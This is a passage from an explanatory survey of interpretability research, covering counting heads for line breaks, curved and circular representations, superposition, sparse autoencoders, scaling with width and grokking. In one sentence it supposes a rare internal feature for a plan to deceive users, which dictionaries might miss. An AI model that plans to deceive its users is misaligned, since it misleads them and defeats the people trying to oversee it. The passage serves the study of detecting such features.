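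Next the model has to compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads do this by matching the current position against an earlier line break, where the model stores the width. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and an equal width point in fairly different directions, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After these heads apply their weights to both, the vector for each width has a cosine similarity close to 1 with the vector for a slightly smaller count. The heads have in effect rotated one curve onto the other with a small offset, so they attend strongly to the earlier break when the line is nearly full, whatever the width.

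One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two. Gurnee and colleagues report that after finding one head, they correctly predicted that others must exist. Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

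The clearest forecast was that the model would miscount characters if several heads in the first layer attended to something other than the previous line break. These heads estimate the count from the number of tokens since that break, at roughly four characters each, with a correction for long and short tokens.

The researchers examined the heads on a wider range of text and found that in listings of code changes, they sometimes attended to "@@" instead of the previous line break. Programmers use "@@" as a separator in these listings, so restarting the count there may make sense. The researchers then put "@@" into the aluminum example, a passage about chemistry where restarting the count makes no sense. Although the line lengths hadn't changed, the heads split their attention as expected and the prediction of a line break was no longer reliable.

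The researchers tried 180 two-character sequences to see whether any odd string would do this. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly those associated with code or separators, had a much larger effect. The more a sequence drew the counting heads away, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. The "@@" trick also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter.

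This forecast was about an unfamiliar kind of input, and it could have failed, since the heads might have ignored "@@" outside code or later layers might have corrected the count. But it was loose. The researchers predicted that the count would become less accurate but not by how much, and they found the other disruptive strings by trying them. They already knew how the heads responded to "@@" in code, so the new step was from code to prose. The forecast came from a close study of one model's attention heads, and nobody could have derived it from the linear representation hypothesis or even from the curve.

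The curve itself seems to be less specific to Claude. Todd and colleagues worked with a similar helix for the character count in Llama-3.1-8B. Training that model towards an ideal helix reduced its average error in placing line breaks from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6.

If a concept lies on a curve, edits along a straight line should go wrong partway. The interpretability company Goodfire shows this in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, using a small model that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along the curve for the car's position makes the car move smoothly. Moving it in a straight line between the same two points produces garbled images, and sometimes the car jumps to another place whose activation lies on that line. Goodfire chose this example to promote its approach, so it doesn't show how often straight-line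 edits fail.

### Deriving the shape in advance

Researchers found most of these circles and curves before explaining them. In several papers from 2026, researchers try to work out from more basic facts what form a representation should take.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with how often words occur near each other. Suppose that for any two months this depends only on the time between them, once we allow for how common each month's name is. June and August should then be related in the same way as November and January. The researchers study word embedding models, simple forerunners of today's language models that learn one vector per word from such counts. They prove that with this symmetry, the vector for a month at position x in the year is made of waves:

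(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

Here x covers the year from −1 to 1. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, aₙ² is proportional to 1 / (1 + σ²π²n²), where σ sets how gradual the fall is. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add smaller and faster ripples. With σ = 1, the first pair has about 3.7 times the variance of the second. Successive years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them.

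This could have been wrong if, for example, the months had come out in the wrong order or the years had formed a closed loop. The predicted shapes closely matched those in both word embeddings and language models, although researchers already knew about the circles and σ is a free parameter. Some predictions were new. Plotting any two of the main directions for years against each other should give a particular family of looping curves, and a linear probe for the year should improve at a particular rate as it uses more directions. Both predictions held in embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

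Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The circle survived, with the months in the right order, so it does not come only from those counts. (They left out May, which has other meanings.) They explain this by pointing out that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", so the counts for the rest of the vocabulary still reflect the time of year. A handful of seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, which supports this explanation. The wider theory is more convincing as an account of language, but it is harder to test by deleting data, because the circle can come from almost anywhere in the vocabulary.

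Anyone can compute these statistics before training a model, which makes the theory attractive for forecasting. However, it predicts only the shape of the representation, and GPT-2's weekday answers show that knowing the shape may help little in predicting what a model will do. The proofs are also limited to word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas a language model adjusts its representation of "May" to the context.

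In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue instead from the architecture, in which attention heads and the final layer read the residual stream through linear maps. They prove that if such a map can read a feature, the relevant part of the activation must lie in the same subspace in every context. This follows because a linear map always takes the same weighted sums, and any part of the activation at right angles to the weights doesn't affect the result. Experiments therefore can't refute the theorem, but it applies only to features that a linear map can read, and it doesn't establish that all important features are of this kind.

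A riskier consequence is that a network with a non-linear final layer should be able to store things differently. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with such a layer to do division on a clock with 97 hours. In one run it reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but a linear probe reached only about 20%, and the network's representations of the numbers formed no circle. In other runs they did form a circle, and the probe worked. This counts against the view that training produces linear structure whatever the architecture.

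They also predict that the word "France" alone should give the direction for detecting France in a phrase like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". They compared these directions across the attention heads of Llama 3 8B, using countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions. In at least 86% of heads for each group, a word was more similar to phrases about the same thing than to phrases about others.

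A third line of work starts from a problem with adding. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would be identical. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine each word (the filler) with its position in the sentence (the role) before adding:

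h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and W and b only stretch, rotate and shift the result. Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" be (3, 1), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" gives (1, 0, 2, 0) + (0, 3, 0, 1) = (1, 3, 2, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding just the two word vectors would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

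A network could also distinguish the sentences by using two unrelated directions for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The two accounts differ on new combinations of word and role. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation to a network's activations using sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked when "scientist" was the subject. It should have failed if the directions were unrelated. They also edited a model's activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that it behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In the "scientist" test, though, the combination was only known to be new to the equation. The network may have been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject, so the test doesn't show how the network would handle a combination that was new to it.

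In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) used the same idea to predict how a model's activation should change when one occupation replaces another in a sentence. Inserting the predicted activations had almost exactly the same effects as inserting real ones, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. But the sentences all followed one template, such as "the actor will see the chef", and the researchers chose the roles by hand. For language models, the equation was only guaranteed to capture a little over 60% of the variation in activations, so a large part of that variation may have another form.

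### The case against the strong version

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the weak version of the hypothesis is well supported. In *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, he questions the strong version, which says that everything a network represents has its own direction, and that each direction has one meaning people can recognise. If that were true, researchers might make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones. Smith isn't sure how many people would defend this view outright, but he thinks common methods rely on it.

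Smith objects that researchers who find many directions learn little about anything that takes another form, particularly when they are searching for directions. A system may also act on something that it doesn't store anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because it did well in a long search through possible continuations. The chosen move must appear somewhere inside the program, but the reasons for it may not. Much of this search takes place outside AlphaZero's neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal version of it inside a language model, so the example shows only that a system can act on reasons it doesn't store. Othello-GPT may be a closer case, because it has many local rules for trapped discs and researchers could find no general rule.

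Smith also warns against judging progress by the number of features found. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough sparse autoencoder might learn nine features instead, one for each combination, which would describe the network less well than the original six.

One commenter on the essay goes further and would assume that things are non-linear until someone proves otherwise. But Smith doesn't conclude that researchers should stop looking for directions. The weak version is enough for finding one example of a worrying feature, though guaranteeing that there are none requires something much stronger.

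The line-length study supports this defence of the weak version. Gurnee and colleagues think they probably couldn't have understood the mechanism without their dictionary of single directions, even though the best description turned out to be a curve, which the dictionary had cut into ten pieces. In an example from Goodfire, the single directions were less helpful. A sparse autoencoder took a curve on which words with similar endings lie close together and split it into more than twenty features, with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'". Nobody would guess from those labels that the curve is about rhyme. The weak hypothesis is useful for finding structure, but researchers can't use it to work out what they have missed.

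### Whether the amendments made the hypothesis harder to refute

The claim that every feature has one direction was easy to test, and the days of the week were evidence against it. Its replacement allows features with more than one dimension. If a feature can have any number of dimensions, one can call the whole activation a single feature and fit every possible result, so the replacement needs limits to make predictions.

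Engels and colleagues require features to have few dimensions, resist splitting and lie nearly at right angles to each other. They argue that this makes their version stricter than the old one, and formally they are right. The old formula already allowed circles, because a circle is a sum of two directions with strengths cos θ and sin θ. The new version adds the requirement that whatever varies together should belong to the same feature. But in practice, resistance to splitting is a matter of degree with no agreed threshold. "Few" has meant two dimensions for weekdays and six for line length, so a defender of the hypothesis could accommodate most unexpected results by adding a dimension.

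Olah's requirement that length should represent intensity is less flexible, and the smallest recurrent networks violate it. The theories about particular shapes are also easier to prove wrong than the general hypothesis. Karkada and colleagues would have been wrong if the years had closed into a loop, and McCoy and colleagues would have been wrong if their equation had failed for "scientist". But these theories are also narrower. The theory of co-occurrence applies only to concepts with a natural order or distance, such as time or geography, and Karkada and colleagues say that the shapes researchers have found for hierarchies of concepts remain unexplained.

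## Storing more features than dimensions: the superposition hypothesis

A language model's residual stream is usually a few thousand numbers wide, but the model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, as well as topics, people, tones and grammatical roles. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of 4,000 numbers could hold at most 4,000 features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store many more by letting the directions overlap, which does little harm because only a few features are present in any one text.

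Researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis partly to explain neurons like the one that responds to both Barack Obama and Python lists, but such neurons are weak evidence for it. In the French recipe example, both numbers in the activation depend on both features, even though the two directions are at right angles and so don't overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by directions instead of neurons. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must still be able to read each feature to a stated accuracy.

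### A network that has to compress its input

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network so small and artificial that they knew exactly which features it was supposed to store. It receives a list x of n feature strengths, compresses the list into a vector h of only m numbers, and then tries to reproduce the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its direction, b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1, so features are sparse, or rarely active, when S is high.

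Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it does the same when every feature is always active. But as Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, a network with five dimensions began to store more than five of its 20 features, starting with less important ones. At first it stored them in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

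A case with two equally important features and one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. The network can keep one feature and always guess the average for the other, which gives an expected squared error of

p/3 − p²/4.

Or it can store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read one from positive values of h and the other from negative values. This is exactly right when only one feature is active. When both are, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two strengths, and the expected error is

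p²/3.

Storing both features is better than dropping one when p is below 4/7, and worse when p is above it. At p = 0.05, storing both gives an error of about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for dropping one. The best arrangement therefore switches abruptly as p crosses 4/7. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of switch both in their calculations and in networks they trained.

### Five features in two dimensions

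When the researchers gave a network five equally important features, two dimensions and p = 0.05, the directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. Suppose each direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. The network reads every feature by multiplying h with that feature's direction, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

| Feature | Angle to feature 1 | Reading | After the ReLU |
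|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The largest false readings are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero, which a linear network could not do. A bias of −0.31 would also bring the two smaller, positive false readings to zero, but it would reduce the correct reading to 0.69. Lengthening the directions can offset this reduction, though weak features would still come out too weak. The trained network had only a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

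Suppose features 1 and 3 are both fully active. Their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The network's output for feature 2, which is absent, would then be higher than its output for either feature that is present. Feature 2 alone at strength 0.62 produces the same activation, so no decoder could distinguish the two cases from the activation alone. Such mix-ups add little to the average error at p = 0.05, because only about 2% of inputs have two or more active features, compared with 81% at p = 0.5.

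With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found more of these shapes in separate parts of the space, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. They suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their model and called it "too elegant to be true". They also wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from the wider result to real networks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that measuring superposition exactly requires knowing the true features, and nobody has a list of those for a real model. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis in real models only through its consequences.

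### Recovering the features with a dictionary

If a model's activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, a method that searches for such sums ought to find the list. Sparse autoencoders, with which Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays, are designed to do this. Their dictionaries hold many more directions than an activation has dimensions, and on any given input most of these have a strength of zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

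squared error + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ sets how heavily to penalise the use of entries. The pentagon shows what the penalty is for. An activation of 0.62 along direction 2 could come from feature 2 alone, at a cost of 0.62, or from features 1 and 3 together, at a cost of 2. The autoencoder picks the cheaper explanation. At p = 0.05, feature 2 occurs alone 19 times as often as features 1 and 3 occur as a pair without the others, so the cheaper explanation is usually right.

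The early results looked very good. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, recount how two teams applied the method to small transformers in 2023 and found entries for things such as DNA sequences and legal terms. Others soon scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Finding readable entries gave the hypothesis some support, because the dictionaries could have been full of directions no one could interpret. Many people hoped for the stronger result that the entries were the model's own features.

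A dictionary never rebuilds the activations completely. Korznikov and colleagues trained one with 73,728 entries on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. It used about 160 entries at a time and left 15% of the variation unexplained. Researchers call this remainder dark matter. It may contain rarer features, or structure such as curves that a list of single directions fits badly, but we can't tell which from the overall score.

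Dictionaries also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose describe this in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two runs on the same model produce different lists, at most one can be the definitive list of the model's features.

In March 2025 Google DeepMind published negative results on using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, and Korznikov and colleagues cite several other studies from that year in which the method underperformed or generalised poorly. A linear probe is an obvious alternative when researchers already know which property to look for. The special promise of sparse autoencoders is finding properties that nobody thought to label, but this is much harder to test.

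Readability turned out to be a weaker sign than it seemed. Heap and colleagues stated their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

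The restricted dictionaries scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones. A language model described each entry and then used the description to guess which texts would activate it. The guesses were right about 90% of the time for a fully trained dictionary and 88% for one whose directions had to stay near their starting points. The near-random dictionaries also did as well as trained ones at changing one fact about a place while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72 on a scale up to 1).

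These comparisons are a little less damning than they look, because "near-random" entries can still learn a great deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that may turn by 37 degrees can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was originally at right angles to it. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions are a cleaner test, and they gave mixed results. They explained only 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for a trained dictionary, and scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on changing facts. But when the researchers used the single best entry to detect a concept such as a text's topic or language, fixed random directions did as well as learned ones, at 0.70. With tens of thousands of entries to choose from, one will often match the concept by luck.

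### When the hypothesis is true and the tool fails anyway

Superposition could still be right despite this record, as another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows. They made artificial activations in a space of 100 dimensions by adding up about 20 directions at a time from a list of 3,200, so the hypothesis was true by construction. They also configured the autoencoders with the correct number of entries and the correct number to use at once.

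When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained roughly 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found only three. The fourth kind, which allows a fixed number of active entries for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, the fourth kind recovered only 43% and the others 7 to 9%. They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

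A failed dictionary is poor evidence against superposition, because dictionaries fail even where superposition is certain. And if random directions and untrained models also yield readable entries, then the thousands of readable entries that researchers have labelled can't be strong evidence that a model stores features in superposition.

The rare features matter most for predicting a model's behaviour. A feature representing a plan to deceive users, for example, would presumably be active in very few texts. Dictionaries can still be useful, as the line-length study shows. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, not as a verdict on the method.

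### Error in proportion to width

Overlapping directions cause errors, and with some geometry one can work out how these errors should shrink as a model gets wider. Take two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and rotate the space until the first is (1, 0, 0, …). The overlap between them is now just the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of its m coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so on average

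overlap² = 1/m.

If the model's error comes from squared overlaps between feature directions, doubling its width, m, should halve the error. A different arrangement of the directions won't change this scaling much, because when there are many more directions than dimensions, the largest overlap has to be at least about 1/√m.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first checked this in a version of the toy model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They could push the network towards or away from superposition with a training setting that shrinks or stretches its weight vectors. When there was little superposition, the error came from the features that the network had dropped, so it depended on how common those were. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error should fall as 1/m^(α −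 1). With strong superposition and fairly even frequencies, the error fell as 1/m whatever the exact frequencies. (When a few features were far more common than the rest, it fell faster.)

Language models should scale very differently with width in the two regimes. Token frequencies in text follow a power law with α close to 1, so a model that dropped rare tokens should improve very slowly as width increases, while one that represented every token should improve with an exponent near 1.

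Liu and colleagues tested this on four public families of models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's last layer, which has one vector per token. The average squared overlap between these vectors did fall roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' prediction error on several datasets with

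error = C / m^a + a constant,

where the constant stands for whatever width can't fix, such as the fact that nobody can predict every next word. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From DeepMind's published Chinchilla results of 2022 they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06, because in those models the number of parameters grew as m^2.52 and the error fell as the 0.35th power of the number of parameters.

An exponent of 0.91 means that doubling the width removes 47% of the reducible error, instead of the 50% implied by an exponent of 1. That is close for a theory that starts from random vectors and derives the value of 1 from geometry, without being adjusted to fit the language models. But the scaling results were already public, so the theory explained a known pattern rather than forecasting the error of a model that didn't exist yet. It is still better than an explanation invented to fit the results,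 because it could have failed.

The measured overlaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because by the argument above, an untrained last layer of random numbers would also have squared overlaps of about 1/m. The more interesting evidence is that the error also falls roughly as 1/m, but the effect of width is hard to isolate because developers usually make wider models deeper as well. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that in a well-designed model the error due to depth should be about as large as the error due to width, in which case the total would still fall roughly as 1/m. They also mention an older theory that gives the same exponent by assuming that many parts of a network do the same job with independent noise, although they think it less relevant to language models. Superposition should produce an exponent near 1, but other mechanisms could too.

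If tokens are the right features to count, the law should break down in future models once their width matches their vocabulary size, because every token could then have its own dimension. Liu and colleagues add that language probably contains more independent things than there are tokens, so the law may hold beyond that width, which makes the forecast hard to refute. Researchers can also predict a larger model's average error by extending the curve for existing models, without any theory of what happens inside them.

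Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, have since found that the 1/m law has a lower limit as well. In toy networks with 10,000 equally common features, a narrow network gave some features a proper direction and others almost none. Below a critical width, extra dimensions mainly let in more features and the error fell slowly. Above it, every feature had a direction and the error fell as 1/m. If k features are active at once on average and there are n in total, the critical width grows roughly as

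k × log(n/k).

The researchers derived this from an approximation and then confirmed it in trained networks. The fraction of features stored rose smoothly until it reached 1, instead of switching abruptly as it did with two features and one dimension, so some of what Elhage and colleagues saw in very small networks doesn't carry over to larger ones. We don't know k and n for a real language model, so we can't compute its critical width, but we could look for the predicted bend in the error of very narrow models.

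### How many features fit

A layer can store only a limited number of features in a usable form. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first is that a model represents features linearly, meaning that its activation is a sum of feature directions. The second, which linear probes rely on, is that the features are linearly accessible, meaning that a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to read each one.

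Let n be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, results from the 2000s in compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, show that about k × log(n/k) dimensions are enough. (Guo and colleagues' critical width contains the same expression.) For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² × log n dimensions are enough and at least about (k² / log k) × log(n/k) are necessary.

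The square arises because errors add up. When k features are active, the reading of any one can pick up interference from all the others, and in the worst case all the interference has the same sign. To keep the total below a tolerance ε, each overlap has to be smaller than ε/k. Random directions have overlaps that small once m is around (k/ε)² × log n.

Suppose there are a million features, with ten active at once. Ignoring constants, which matter for real sizes but not for the comparison, the non-linear formula gives about 115 dimensions and the linear formula, k² × log n, gives about 1,380. Increasing the total to a billion features raises the linear figure only to about 2,070, while keeping a million features but having 20 active at once raises it to about 5,500. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends much more on how many features are active together than on how many there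 are in total.

Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear decoder doesn't significantly raise the limit. The ReLU was decisive in the toy model, but that network minimises its average error, which can stay low even if the network confuses features 1 and 3 with feature 2 on a few rare inputs. The bound is for a decoder that has to get every combination of k features right. Shi and colleagues warn that capacity results often appear to conflict because they assume different decoders, feature distributions or tolerances.

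The bounds alone don't require readable features to have nearly perpendicular directions. Each feature has two vectors, one that the model adds to its activation and one that reads the feature back, and each reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' added vectors. For example, suppose the model adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". These vectors are only 45 degrees apart, but reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) recovers both perfectly. Garg and colleagues show that nearly all the added vectors can point in almost the same direction without raising the required width beyond about k² × log n. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, however, different features do need nearly perpendicular directions. So one can't infer from the bounds alone what a dictionary's entries should look like.

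A network also has to compute with its features, which takes far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, including detecting whether both features in a pair are present, N neurons can compute at most about N² / log N new features. If we again ignore constants, representing a million features might take tens of neurons, while computing a million takes thousands. This limits how far a company can compress a model without removing some of its abilities.

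Limits on what is possible are weak evidence of what training achieves. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two ways to hand-build networks that compute in superposition. The method Hänni and colleagues proposed in 2024 uses a layer of width m to imitate a circuit about m^1.5 wide. Adler and Shavit's gets close to m² by applying a threshold after each step. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses layers that detect whether several features are all present. Setting the bias at the midpoint instead of its best value reduces the number of features such a layer can tolerate to its fourth root, which would turn a million into about 32. A model's width alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

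The claim that real models have more features than dimensions is plausible and fits how error falls with width. Superposition also implies that predicting behaviour from a model's weights will be difficult. Where directions overlap, the weights seem to connect unrelated features, just as the pentagon produced false readings of 0.31. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central obstacle to reasoning about a whole model. For a single input, researchers can avoid the problem by tracing only the features that were active. To forecast behaviour on untried inputs, they would have to separate the real connections from the accidental ones.

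## Sudden changes in training: modular addition and induction heads

A language model's average error falls fairly smoothly as the model gets wider, but a particular ability can appear abruptly partway through training. Developers would like warning of such changes, especially when the ability could be harmful. Researchers have identified the circuits behind two of them. One occurs in small networks that learn modular addition, and the other occurs early in the training of nearly every language model.

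### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a small network can memorise its training examples, do badly on other examples for a long time, and then start getting those right too. They called this grokking and found that networks given fewer training examples needed more training before it happened.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. They used 113 instead of 12, which gave 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did poorly on the test sums. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training sums), its accuracy on the test sums rose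 to nearly 100%.

The researchers trained the network with weight decay, a penalty that steadily pushes all the weights towards zero. Without this or a similar penalty, their networks never grokked.

### Adding by rotation

The network turns addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, with every step moving a fixed angle w around it, and stores the position as a cosine and a sine. For the sum a + b, it then has to add two angles, which it can do by multiplying and adding the stored values:

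cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score:

score = cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b on the clock gets the highest score.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network starts with 9 at 270 degrees, stored as (0, −1), and 5 at 150 degrees, stored as (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give

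cos = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The score for 2 is 1, but the scores for 1 and 3 are both 0.87, uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which each hour moves 150 degrees instead of 30, separates them:

| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
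| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. With 113 hours, the lead on any single circle would be much smaller, because the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles, which they call its key frequencies.

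A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When the researchers replaced the scores with this sum, the error on the test problems fell. When they instead removed the ten directions that the last layer uses to compute the answer (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the network did worse than if it had given all 113 possible answers equal probability.

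This explanation of a trained transformer is about as complete as any, but nobody predicted the algorithm. One of the researchers, Tom Lieberum, noticed that the network's internals were surprisingly periodic, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights.

### Gradual change beneath the sudden one

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they used two measures to check how much of the algorithm was already present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. To compute *restricted loss*, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's scores and measured the error. A low restricted loss means the rotation algorithm works. To compute *excluded loss*, they removed only the key frequencies and measured the error on the training sums. A low excluded loss means the network can still answer from memory.

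| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Error on test sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Memorisation | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network's error stayed low on the training sums and high on the test sums. But it was coming to rely more on rotation and less on memory, so removing the key frequencies hurt its performance on the training sums more and more. Its error on the test sums fell suddenly only in the last phase, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with the new circuit.

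These two measures would have given a developer thousands of epochs' warning, but only if the developer already knew the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained four networks on the same task, addition modulo 113, from different random starting weights. The first network used frequencies 16, 30 and 56, the second used 43, 49, 52 and 53, and the other two used different sets. The frequencies from one run are therefore of little use for monitoring the next.

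Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies those are. The concentration rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, when the test error was already dropping. They say they lack a way to predict when the change will come. Other researchers have tried to predict grokking in small networks. *To grok or not to grok* (2023), for example, cites a paper called *Predicting grokking long before it happens*.

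### A theory that predicted something new

Why should a network give up a memorised solution that already gets every training example right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights)

Here α sets the strength of weight decay. Even a network that gets every training example right can reduce its prediction error by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If a network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, it can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

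On this account, grokking needs a circuit that generalises, is more efficient than the memorising circuit, and takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which they could adjust all three properties. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, the test error never fell. When they made both circuits equally fast to learn, the test error fell straight away.

A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A circuit that can add handles new sums without larger weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the adding circuit needs 1,000 units of squared weight and memorising needs one unit per sum. Memorising then requires less squared weight until the dataset reaches 1,000 sums, after which adding requires less. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

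To check the assumption about how large the weights need to be, they trained some networks on sums with random answers, which a network can only memorise. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while networks that relied almost entirely on rotation did not.

The researchers then predicted two kinds of behaviour that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported. The first was *ungrokking*, in which a network that has learned to add gradually loses that ability when it is trained further on a small subset of the sums it has already seen. This should happen if the subset is below the critical size, because memorising is then more efficient, even though the network already gets every sum in the subset right and receives no new or conflicting examples.

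Varma and colleagues observed ungrokking, as predicted, when they trained networks on the full set of sums and then continued training on subsets of different sizes. Accuracy on the sums they had left out was high for larger subsets and close to zero for smaller ones, with a sharp drop between them. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, because it affects the penalties on both circuits equally. The accuracy curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Ungrokking also appeared on many other tasks.

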